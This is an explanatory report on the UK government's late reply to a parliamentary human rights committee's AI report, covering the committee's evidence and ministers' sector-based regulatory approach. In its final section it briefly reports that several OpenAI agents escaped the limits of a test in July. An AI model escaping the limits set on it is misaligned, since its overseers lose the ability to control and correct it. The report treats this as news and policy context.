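# The UK government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights report on AI

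## The report, the two-month deadline and the overdue reply

The Joint Committee on Human Rights is a group of MPs and peers in the UK Parliament who examine how law and policy affect human rights. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, they concluded that existing law leaves people exposed to harm from artificial intelligence, and called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. By convention, the government had two months to reply. It had not done so by 17 November, three days after the deadline, and by early December neither a reply nor an official explanation for the delay had been found.

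Ministers are late in replying, but they have not rejected the committee's recommendations. Departments often answer committees late for reasons that have little to do with a report's merits, and the government's own guidance allows for some delay. The statement that no reply existed may also be out of date, since it comes from a letter that campaigners and academics sent to the Prime Minister on 17 November. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group and one of the signatories' organisations, republished the letter unchanged on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), so the later date is little evidence that there was still no reply by then.

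### The committee and its inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has twelve members, six from the House of Commons and six from the House of Lords. Six members are Labour, including the chair, Alex Sobel MP, three are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat. The other, Lord Alton of Liverpool, is a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party group. Labour is also in government, so ministers must answer a committee on which their own party holds half the seats. The committee can demand documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. It does not take up individual cases and cannot oblige ministers to adopt its recommendations.

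The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its AI inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law and regulation were enough to protect human rights as AI spread. At the first hearing, on 2 July, it questioned David Leslie, a professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, and the lawyer Ravi Naik. The transcript is the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings in total. Its specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, who works on law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham.

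In early 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from companies, regulators and finally the government, according to the schedule on UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* page. The witnesses on 14 January included James Drayson of the AI company Locai Labs and Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero. Google's global head of human rights appeared a week later. On 4 February the committee heard from three regulators that already deal with some AI harms: Ofcom, which oversees communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Meta and Microsoft sent witnesses on 25 February. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, followed them that afternoon and took thirteen numbered questions, which are published in the committee's *Uncorrected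 oral evidence* (2026).

Ten members were present when the committee agreed its final text on 9 September, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, an article for the trade publication PPC Land. The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 59 numbered findings. Of these, 39 are conclusions, which record what the committee believes, and 20 are recommendations, which ask the government to act. Ministers now have to answer the recommendations.

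The committee wants an AI Bill that sorts AI systems by risk and gives full effect to the Framework Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights that the UK has signed but not ratified. The Bill would ban some uses of AI, along with very powerful systems that risk widespread harm or loss of human control. Other high-risk systems would need official approval before anyone could supply or use them. Developers and deployers of AI would have legal duties to prevent harm, and people would have a right to know when AI is affecting them. The committee also wants stronger safeguards on automated decisions and, according to its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a single independent oversight body with a basis in statute.

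### Where the two months come from

The committee states on the opening page of its report that "The Government has two months to respond." The deadline comes from a set of instructions to civil servants, usually called the Osmotherly Rules. The current text is the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), and the government's web page for the rules, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010), lists no later version. Under the rules, departments "should aim" to give a considered response within two months of a report's publication. The same timetable applies to joint committees of both Houses, unless the committee agrees to a longer one.

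Lord Bassam of Brighton gave the same undertaking on joint committees for the government in October 2004, a decade before the 2014 text, in a written answer in the records of the UK Parliament. Complaints about it also go back years. In January 2015 Lord Lexden asked in the Lords whether ministers had any plans to make their replies better and more punctual. Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Reports* (2015) records the answer that departments aimed to reply within two months and that the government would help with individual cases of delay.

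All of this is convention. Ministers who miss the deadline break no law, and no court or parliamentary officer can order them to reply. The duty to reply is somewhat firmer than the deadline. In its *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee*, UK Parliament says the government "must" formally respond and "should" do so within two months.

Under the Osmotherly Rules, a department can justify taking longer if the report is complex or technical, or if the reply depends on other reports or outside events. A minister should then write to the committee's chair, or an official to its clerk, giving the reasons and a likely date for the reply. The department can send an interim response within the two months and a fuller one later. It should not delay a reply beyond six months (14 March 2027 for the AI report) unless the circumstances are exceptional.

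A reply usually takes one of three forms. The Cabinet Office prescribes a command paper, a formal government document laid before Parliament, for matters of substance. A memorandum or a letter to the chair is enough for lesser recommendations, and the committee normally publishes it. Ministers may also reply by speaking in the House. They must give any reply to Parliament before anyone else. Given the 20 recommendations and the proposed Act of Parliament, a command paper would be the natural choice here, though ministers could send a letter instead.

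In its reply, the government typically marks each recommendation as accepted, accepted in part, rejected or noted. The Cabinet Office does not define these words in its section on replies, and none of them legally binds ministers. An acceptance is most useful when it includes a date, because the committee can then check whether the government has acted on time. In a 2018 reply to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, HM Treasury said the government agreed with a recommendation about National Lottery funding and would carry it out by that autumn.

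The government can partially accept a report while refusing specific proposals. In April 2025 it replied to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other committees, about strategic thinking in Whitehall. A summary by Beyond the Vote (2025), a website that digests committee papers, describes the reply as a partial acceptance. Ministers welcomed scrutiny of their strategic thinking, but they declined to bring back the National School of Government and rejected a proposed new committee on national priorities. They could similarly accept that people need protection from AI but refuse the AI Bill. If they only "note" a recommendation, they are, in ordinary usage, promising nothing. The explanation given for each response will therefore matter more than its label.

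### What a committee can do about a late reply

The Women and Equalities Committee sent its report on cosmetic procedures to the Department of Health and Social Care on 18 February 2026 and expected a reply by 18 April. A written question was tabled on 18 May about when the reply would appear. Karin Smyth, the health minister, answered on 1 June that it would come after a consultation, as Parallel Parliament's *Breasts* (2026) records. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter from Smyth with the same message, which came out on 12 June.

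Four days later Sarah Owen, a Labour member of that committee, raised the delay in the Commons. She called it "a significant disrespect" to the committee, its staff and the victims who had given evidence (Owen, *2026 Comments on Delayed Response from Department of Health and Social Care*, 2026). The Deputy Speaker agreed that the two-month convention was long-standing and that departments should explain any delay, but said, "I have no power to compel the Department to produce a response" (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2026). She referred Owen to the Table Office, which advises MPs on parliamentary questions and motions.

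Other committees have gone further. Toby Perkins MP complained to the government in February 2026 that his committee had received no reply, no expected date and no explanation, in a letter quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026). In 2023 the Levelling Up, Housing and Communities Committee published a report about late replies and asked for a formal review. The department it scrutinises had answered none of its seven reports from the 2022–23 session on time, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Levelling Up Committee calls for formal review over “egregiously overdue” responses*. Committee chairs have also complained jointly about the quality and timeliness of replies across government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website. The human rights committee could take any of these steps, or ask Narayan to return and explain the delay in person, all of which would work by embarrassing the government.

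The government's reply to another committee's AI report gives some idea of a normal wait. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on AI and copyright on 6 March 2026, and the government answered on 15 May with its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). The reply took ten weeks, nine days more than two months. For the human rights committee's report, the ten-week point was 23 November.

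However, the copyright reply was probably easier to write, because the government had already settled its position and needed only to repeat it. The law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026) explains that ministers said they had no current plans to amend copyright law. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, welcomed that the response "confirms what it set out in March", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). To answer the human rights report, the government has to decide whether to legislate for almost every organisation that builds or uses AI.

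### A new Prime Minister, and how to read the silence

The ministers responsible for the reply had been in post for less than two months when the report came out. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister as the inquiry was ending, with the same party still in power. On 20 July 2026 Narayan was promoted to Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, with the right to attend Cabinet. He holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. His old department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was abolished in the reorganisation.

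In its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was optimistic about these changes. AI now had more prominence in government, and because Narayan had kept the brief, members thought the evidence he and others had given them would still be useful to policy-makers. They said they looked forward to working with him.

The signatories of the November letter took a darker view of what followed. There were ten of them, all from organisations that work on rights, technology or trade, including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, the Public Law Project, the legal reform group JUSTICE and a research centre at the University of Cambridge. They addressed the letter to Burnham and copied it to Narayan. They asked for an AI Bill that would:

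- place mandatory obligations on those involved at every stage of an AI system's life,
- prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights,
- guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold companies and public bodies to account,
- ratify the Framework Convention, and
- contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The first four points follow the committee's recommendations closely. The signatories also wrote that they feared the missing reply reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". They were right to present this as a concern rather than a finding. The deadline had fallen on a Saturday and they were writing on the following Tuesday. A delay of two working days is weak evidence, and the letter from Open Rights Group and the others contains no information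 about what was happening inside government. Their wider complaint, that ministers have promoted AI energetically without passing a comprehensive law to govern it, does not depend on the date of the reply.

The delay could have several innocent explanations, although no minister has publicly offered any. The most likely is that departments need to agree on the reply. Under the Cabinet Office guidance, a command paper will probably need collective ministerial approval if it touches on other departments' responsibilities, contains new policy or is likely to be politically controversial. A serious answer to this report could do all three, since the committee wants rules that would apply to the police, employers, the benefits system and technology companies. Agreement would be harder to reach for a government that is still settling its AI policy, and for a minister whose job spans two departments,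 one of them newly reorganised.

Ministers may also want to answer two committees together. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security. It covers some of the same subjects: official access to AI models, safety evidence before release, a power to stop dangerous systems, and liability for harm. A joint answer would make sense, and the Osmotherly Rules allow a department to wait for other reports. But *Guardrails for growth* came out four days after the first deadline, 14 November. Replies to it are due by 18 January 2027, so it might explain a delay into the new year better than it explains the failure to meet the first deadline.

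None of these reasons would have stopped ministers from sending the committee a short letter with an expected date for the reply, as the guidance asks. They may have sent one privately. If they did not, they have neglected the easiest part of the convention, and the committee has a fair complaint whatever the eventual reply contains. The new government has also shown that it can answer a long list of AI recommendations. By 6 October it had accepted all 44 proposals from a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). But that commission was not a parliamentary committee, and it dealt with one sector, where ministers were willing to agree.

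The Osmotherly Rules also affect what ministers can say in public before the formal reply. Departments should avoid comments that seem to anticipate it, and by convention they do not give immediate verdicts on recommendations. Ministers may still rebut criticism, correct errors and respond at once where the government's policy is already "established and clear". Their speeches and answers since September are therefore reasonable evidence of settled policy, though not mentioning a particular recommendation says little about whether the government will accept it.

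## The committee's case that existing law does not protect people

The Joint Committee on Human Rights accepts that many existing laws can apply to AI, but argues that the people AI harms often cannot use them. To enforce a right, someone has to know that an AI system affected them, find out why it produced its result, work out who is responsible and pay for a claim. The committee thinks AI makes these steps harder, and that one error can affect huge numbers of people very quickly. It wants the law to prevent harm because individuals have little chance of putting it right afterwards.

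Most of the British cases that witnesses described involve tools that do one job, such as scoring a person's risk of reoffending. A few involve generative AI, which produces text or images and can be built into other companies' products. The committee wants a single law to cover both, although they raise rather different legal problems.

### Why AI makes rights harder to use

The committee's first point is that AI systems are "black boxes", meaning it is often unclear why they produced a particular result. Kevin Fong, a hospital doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that machines that trace the heart's electrical activity have suggested diagnoses since he qualified in 1998. He said the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis, because medical training covers how the machine works and where it goes wrong. But with some AI systems nobody can explain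 explicitly how the algorithm reached its answer, and Fong said he did not know how to apportion responsibility for relying on one. The transcripts of the committee's hearings are uncorrected, so witnesses had not yet had a chance to amend their words.

People also may not know that a system was involved in a decision about them. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant. Meredith and her family discovered through their own research that an algorithm was scoring patients and that its design favoured older people. Changing other details about her would not have produced an offer of a liver. Carlo, who was retelling a newspaper investigation, said that no human oversaw the score and that patients could not appeal. Equality law covers age, though it allows a hospital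 to treat patients differently by age if it can justify doing so. But Meredith could not have considered a claim until she knew the score existed.

The committee also argues that a biased AI system can harm more people than a prejudiced manager, who can harm only the people they deal with. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the committee that bias in a large language model passes into every product built on it. The organisations using those products often cannot check for this bias. Public bodies are buying AI through more than 1,500 contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for Open Rights Group.

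Carlo's example of harm at this scale was a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm, which she told the Joint Committee on Human Rights had "wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefits reviews". In her next sentence she was more cautious, and put the errors at "a significant proportion" of the people flagged. In either case, a human caseworker would be unlikely to make so many mistakes.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, was not sure that any of this was new. He said economists and other social scientists have always used large numbers to predict behaviour, so perhaps machines just do it faster. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at JUSTICE, told the committee that the speed comes with a "veneer of neutrality", which tempts overstretched public services to trust the result. She added that public law already requires officials to decide each person's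 case on its own circumstances.

Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK had made a related point to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October. These systems give probabilities, and their designers accept that some results will be wrong. But an official who cuts someone's benefits because of a risk score has turned "we think this is happening" into "we know this is happening". This is a good answer to Swayne, but it also slightly weakens the case for new law, because an official who treats a statistical guess as a fact about someone may be breaking an existing legal principle.

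### Equality and non-discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A scoring tool can therefore be unlawful even if it never received information about race. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality.

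Discrimination by an AI system is difficult to prove. David Leslie, the Queen Mary professor who appeared at the first hearing, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights a made-up example of a system that is 80% accurate overall. It could be 98% accurate for one demographic group, if that group made up a little over two-thirds of the people tested, and 40% accurate for another. A developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the difference. Someone from the second group would see only their own result and have no obvious way to get the figures for everyone else.

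Under the Equality Act, once a claimant shows facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate. This helps people who lack direct proof, but they still need those first facts. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026), an academic submission, proposes mandatory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. Reversing the burden would help people who already suspect a particular system, but the assessments would matter more to everyone else because they do not depend on a complaint.

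Removing all the bias may also be impossible. Leslie said that a stereotype in a very large model has no single source in the data that a developer could find and delete. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the committee that developers can design a system to be fair for individuals or for groups, "but very rarely for both". She wanted them to explain which they had chosen and why.

One of the committee's main examples is the use of AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Its summary does not name the system, but the example may refer to the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prison and probation services in England and Wales use to predict reoffending. According to figures obtained by the civil liberties group Statewatch and published in *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, the OASys database held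 more than seven million risk scores. Prisoners complained that they could not challenge false information about themselves. The government planned to replace OASys with a new digital tool in 2026.

OASys is better evidence of weak enforcement than of missing law. The Ministry of Justice is a public authority, so the Equality Act, data protection law and the Human Rights Act all apply to it. Data protection law already gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. OASys has been in use since 2001, so if prisoners still cannot get errors corrected, the cause is probably older than the recent growth of AI. A new AI law would not help without better enforcement.

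Durham police had a similar tool, which Carlo described to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool scored a suspect's risk of reoffending before officers decided whether to prosecute or to offer a rehabilitation programme. Big Brother Watch found that the suspect's postcode carried significant weight. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, another witness, tèmítópé lasade-anderson, explained that the police already have more contact with people in poorer areas, so they hold more data about them. A tool built on that data will send the police back to the same areas, where they will collect still more. She runs Glitch, a charity that campaigns against discrimination towards Black women through technology, and she thought cleaning up the data would not solve this. The Equality Act would still apply, but suspects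 would have to know how the tool had scored them, and other people like them, before they could use the Act.

The committee also mentions software that flags workers for disciplinary action "without reasonable cause". This is the least supported of its main examples, since the summary names no employer or product and gives no figures. Leslie had told the committee about tools that monitor how engaged and enthusiastic employees seem to be at work, which at least suggests how such flags might arise. An employee who loses their job can often claim unfair dismissal, and one whom the software singles out because of race or disability can claim discrimination. But if the software flags people of every group more or less at random, a worker who gets a warning or closer supervision may have little to sue over except the use of their data. Birtwistle told the committee that employment and recruitment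 had no regulator of their own either. This looks like a gap in the law, although the committee's case for closing it would be stronger with evidence of how often workers are wrongly flagged.

### Privacy and data protection

UK data protection law consists mainly of the UK GDPR, which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. Organisations need a lawful reason to use personal data, and they must use it fairly and keep it accurate. People can ask to see their data, have it corrected or erased, and object to some uses of it. The lawyer Ravi Naik told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that these rights are a "really strong bulwark" against AI systems in theory, and he stressed the words "in theory".

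One technical problem is that a language model has no single record that someone can correct, as an ordinary database does, because information about a person is spread across the whole model. Naik asked what correction would mean in that case. The company could change the underlying model, or it could just use hidden instructions to stop the model repeating the error. He thought that if people opt out, companies should remove their information from the model itself.

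Fong told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a man in Norway who faced this problem, and whose lawyer Fong's podcast had interviewed. The man asked a language model about himself, and it generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his three children. The answer also included his correct town and roughly correct ages for his children. He complained to the company, got little response and took legal action. Britain also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, but the law does not spell out how a company should apply that duty to a model that generates its answers as it goes along.

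Witnesses were more worried about a recent change to the rules on automated decisions. Data protection law used to restrict fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as refusing them credit. An organisation could usually make them only if the law authorised it, a contract required it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened these limits. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the committee that organisations no longer needed individual consent. According to Computer Weekly, Carlo said the Act had "decimated" people's protection by removing the assumption that such decisions were prohibited.

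That was probably too strong. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the change came with safeguards, including a right to information when a machine has made the decision. She was concerned about decisions that AI helps a human to make, where no equivalent right applies. If software recommends refusing a benefits claim and an official agrees after a quick look, the claimant may never find out that the software played a part. The committee made a similar point in its press release, saying it does not think that having a "human in the loop" is enough to make human involvement meaningful.

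This is the clearest gap in the law that witnesses identified. Organisations have general duties to tell people how they use personal data, but Wong said that people may not know AI is in use, and that simply informing them is not enough. Better enforcement of the automated decision rules would not help someone affected by a decision that those rules do not cover.

Hooper argued that there was a second gap, because whether people have a right to know about an algorithm depends on the kind of data it uses, and data protection law does not cover "proxy data", such as a postcode that stands in for race. This is too broad, because a postcode attached to an identifiable person is still personal data, so the ordinary rules apply to it. Her point is strongest when limited to the extra protection that the law gives to information about race, health or religion, which a postcode usually lacks. The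 Equality Act partly fills the gap, because indirect discrimination does not depend on what type of data an organisation used.

Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, blamed the government more than the technology. It told the committee that it had "never seen a technology deployed in the UK with this level of abandon". It argued that ministers had missed chances for nearly a decade to create proper legal bases for AI tools while still promoting their use.

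### The right to an effective remedy

The European Convention on Human Rights requires countries to provide an effective remedy when someone's rights are violated. The UK does this mainly through the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach Convention rights and lets people take them to court. But the Act generally does not cover private companies, which build most AI.

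Naik told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people can still sue a company under other laws. The courts have used the Convention right to private life to develop a claim for misuse of private information. A court can also order a company to comply with data protection law, which may suit a claimant who wants to stop a system from doing something rather than receive money. Naik had sought such an order in Tanya O'Carroll's case against Meta.

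Very few people can afford to do this. Naik said enforcing a right against a private company could cost a seven-figure sum, before seeking damages. He had turned away people with strong cases because, even if his firm worked for nothing, they would risk having to pay the other side's costs. Legal aid is mostly for claims against the state, and Naik questioned whether this still made sense when private companies hold so much power.

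Naik thought that most people with a human rights claim against the government would get legal aid. Lefley was less optimistic about suing public bodies. Judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, is slow and expensive. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the widespread use of AI by public authorities and police had led to only one case about police facial recognition. A lack of cases can mean a lack of unlawful conduct, but people also cannot challenge a system that they do not know about.

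Sexualised deepfakes are the committee's most serious example of a missing remedy. Anyone can now make these fake images from an ordinary photograph. In evidence to the committee, lasade-anderson cited figures from #MyImageMyChoice, an advocacy group. In the year before the group's 2024 research, 98% of the deepfakes found online were sexually explicit and 99% showed women. The number of new ones had risen by 17,000% between 2019 and 2023. The starting number was presumably small, and the figures do not show how many victims live in the UK, but the problem has almost certainly grown enormously.

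Sharing such images was already a crime under the Online Safety Act when lasade-anderson gave evidence in October 2025, but she complained that victims themselves got nothing from this. The Women and Equalities Committee had asked the government to extend the criminal injuries compensation scheme to sexual offences committed online, and to create a quick, cheap civil process like the one in British Columbia. Ministers rejected both proposals, saying that the Act already served the purpose of the civil process. She replied that using the Act was costly and often gave individuals no route to redress.

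She also argued that the images violate the Convention rights to private life and to freedom from degrading treatment. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted, in *Volodina v Russia*, that online abuse of this kind can breach the right to private life. But that case was against a state, so it would help a victim whose government had failed to protect her more than one who wanted to sue the man who made the image.

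Deepfake victims therefore face both a gap in the law and difficulty enforcing it. Ministers knowingly left the law without compensation or a cheap civil process for victims. Naik, who has acted for victims of image abuse, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the people responsible are often abroad or hide behind foreign companies. Legal action sometimes provokes them into publishing more. A British AI Bill could put duties on the companies whose tools make the images, but it would do little to reach an anonymous abuser overseas.

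### Missing law or weak enforcement?

Of the witnesses, Leslie put the most blame on enforcement. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain already had equality and human rights law, but that there had been "tremendous enforcement gaps". He called it one of the scandals of recent years that the UK had not used its existing laws on data protection, intellectual property and monopolies to influence how companies develop AI. He also wanted new law, including requirements to assess risks before a system is in use. He thought transparency and accountability were "low-hanging fruits" for legislation, because rules on them would not depend on the type of AI.

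Naik disagreed. He argued that a duty to be accountable would not make anyone accountable, because regulators find the technology difficult and courts are expensive. He also pointed out that transparency means different things to different people, since a regulator might need to see the code, while a benefits claimant mostly needs to know why they lost their money.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators told the committee in February 2026 that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. The evidence supports them, although regulators have an interest in asking for bigger budgets. Naik said the Information Commissioner's Office cannot pursue every complaint to its conclusion, and Birtwistle told the committee that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had said its funding limited its work on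 AI.

The most systematic evidence on whether existing rights work came from a legal study that the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned from AWO, Naik's law firm. The lawyers considered four hypothetical situations in which AI caused harm, and asked which laws would apply and whether someone could realistically use them. They marked good protection green and bad protection red, and most of the answers were red. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people's data and human rights "will not function in most cases for most people". Because the cases were hypothetical and judged by lawyers who bring such claims for a living, the study cannot show how often real claims fail. It was also published before the 2025 Act, which made automated decisions easier.

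The committee is therefore right that existing law often fails to protect people, but its examples do not all support the same solution. Properly funded regulators could investigate OASys, the benefits algorithm and police scoring tools under existing law, without waiting for a prisoner or claimant to complain. This would also address Mackenzie-Gray Scott's concern that members of the public should not have to discover and challenge harmful systems themselves. But more funding would not create a right to know that AI had influenced a human decision, or compensate the victim of a deepfake. Both would require changes to the law, which Parliament could make by amending existing Acts. The case for a new AI law depends more on the committee's argument that someone should have to check these systems before they harm anyone.

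## The government's case for relying on existing regulators

Ministers do not deny that AI can harm people, and they think Britain's existing regulators should police it, each applying existing law in its own field. Defenders of this sector-based approach argue that AI has too many uses for one set of rules, that specialist regulators understand their fields better than a new body would, and that a broad new law could slow growth or quickly go out of date.

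The approach dates from March 2023, when the Conservative government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers asked regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The principles had no legal force. Labour kept the approach after it won the 2024 election and also promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced one. When the committee says that people cannot get redress, it is therefore accusing ministers of missing one of the policy's original aims.

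In practice, regulators look mainly at how an organisation uses AI, and much less at the underlying model. If a company uses a language model to sort job applications, the Information Commissioner's Office can ask whether it handled the applicants' data lawfully, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can ask whether it discriminated, but neither licenses the model. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly.

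Ministers call this regulation "at the point of use". Narayan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentary answer of 28 April, that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated there. He used the phrase again in the Commons in May, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. He listed the approach alongside the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, and support for the private firms that check AI systems.

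### What Narayan told the committee

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the policy to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He compared AI to statistical methods, which people can also use for almost anything. He said there was "no difference" in legal responsibility between AI and linear regression, a standard way of predicting one number from others that predates computers.

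The government's case for relying on existing regulators is better than it may sound, because any law about AI has to define AI, and companies would then have a reason to argue that their products fall outside the definition. Some of the older tools that worried the committee's witnesses are probably quite simple. When Lord Murray of Blidworth asked about a benefits algorithm that had produced discriminatory results, Narayan could not remember whether it was AI "or whether it was actually just a linear regression model". The distinction makes no difference to a claimant whom the algorithm wrongly flags. Equality law applies to both kinds of tool, but a badly drafted AI Bill might not cover the simpler one.

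Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee and a guest at the session, replied that AI's impacts were radically new, even if the technology itself might not be. Narayan accepted this.

The case for specialist regulators is that a hospital scanner and a CV filter may use similar software but go wrong in very different ways, and someone who knows about hospitals or hiring is more likely to notice the problems. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government regulates better when it can talk about "particular risks and harms". His main example was online safety. The Online Safety Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users interact with each other, but ministers realised that some chatbots fell into none of these categories. They asked Parliament for powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to close the gap, which did not require a general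 AI law.

The chatbot gap also supports Narayan's argument that laws date quickly. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and the Act already needed fixing. He told the committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit future technology. He gave the same reason for loosening the limits on automated decisions in 2025. He thought Parliament should guarantee that people can find out about an automated decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene, rather than specify in statute where organisations could use a new technology.

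Ministers have taken a similar line on data protection. Murray (2026), in *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, told the science committee that the government was requiring the Information Commissioner's Office to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The regulator can choose much of the content so that it can keep up with the technology. However, a summary of the letter describes the code as non-binding guidance, so it may be more useful for helping careful organisations than for restraining others.

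The risk that an AI Bill would go out of date also applies to existing law. The Online Safety Act was existing law when ministers found a gap in it, and their solution was a power to extend the Act later. Parliament could put a similar power into an AI Bill. MPs get less say over how ministers use such powers, but having that option makes the risk of going out of date a fairly weak reason for having no Bill at all.

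Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people too often see innovation and safety as a trade-off, and that the country would benefit from AI only if people trusted it. The government's concern about the cost of regulation shows more clearly in its plan for an AI Growth Lab, where companies could test products with some rules relaxed. He said human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property were "top of mind" as possible red lines, but the government had not finished designing the scheme.

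There is some evidence that regulation delays access to AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI on models that companies release late or not at all outside the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, which has a broad AI law. If that law explained the whole difference, it would affect one release in 25. It probably explains less, since the EU also has its own competition and data rules. Britain depends on foreign models, so delays matter, but these figures suggest that regulation has a modest effect. They are also weak evidence about the effect of rules for organisations that use AI in hiring or policing, which make up much of what the committee wants.

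### The questions he could not answer

The sector-based approach relies on someone noticing gaps in existing law. Onwurah asked whether the government had checked for them. In 2023, the previous science committee had asked for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, but Narayan said he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He said ministers found gaps by reviewing each set of rules and by talking to the public and civil society groups. When Onwurah asked for an example other than online safety, Narayan described the process again without naming one. He agreed that he could be confident about the rules his own department looked after, but not about other sectors.

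That leaves out most of the committee's examples, which come from prisons, benefits offices, police forces and workplaces.

Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the 2025 Act sets conditions for automated decisions, but that most other rules rely on checks after release. Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval first. He replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", and that AISI's work with developers before release partly made up for the lack of prior approval.

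Lord Murray then asked about redress. Narayan said people could sue for breach of contract or negligence, complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, report online harms that Ofcom could take up, or bring an employment claim, though some of these routes worked much better than others. On whether they could cope if AI harmed people on a massive scale, he was worried that wrongdoers would automate faster than regulators. He called this "an ongoing area of concern" and mentioned a new fund to improve regulators' AI skills. The minister and the committee seem to disagree more about whether redress needs a new law than about whether it is inadequate.

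Narayan promised to write to the committee about many of the questions he could not answer. He said he would try to find out whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps. He also offered to explain what powers the Government Digital Service has to enforce AI standards across departments, and how the safeguards on automated decisions are monitored. The committee hoped for a letter within a week or so. His reply, *Correspondence from Kanishka Naranyan MP* (2026), is dated 1 April, five weeks after the hearing, and the committee published it on 16 April. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights still called the law "patchy and confused" and criticised the lack of a single body to co-ordinate AI regulation.

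### The turn towards security

Narayan appeared before the committee just after returning from an AI summit in New Delhi. He was pleased that governments there had talked less about "very long-term questions" and more about harms people were already experiencing, such as threats to children and violence against women and girls. By the autumn, his own statements were mostly about powerful AI systems getting out of control.

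Events probably explain much of the change. In July, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test. On 4 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan for an update in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The same day, Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Narayan made a statement to the Commons on 7 September, a week before the human rights report came out. He later recalled telling MPs that agents built on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, were "increasingly able to act on their own".

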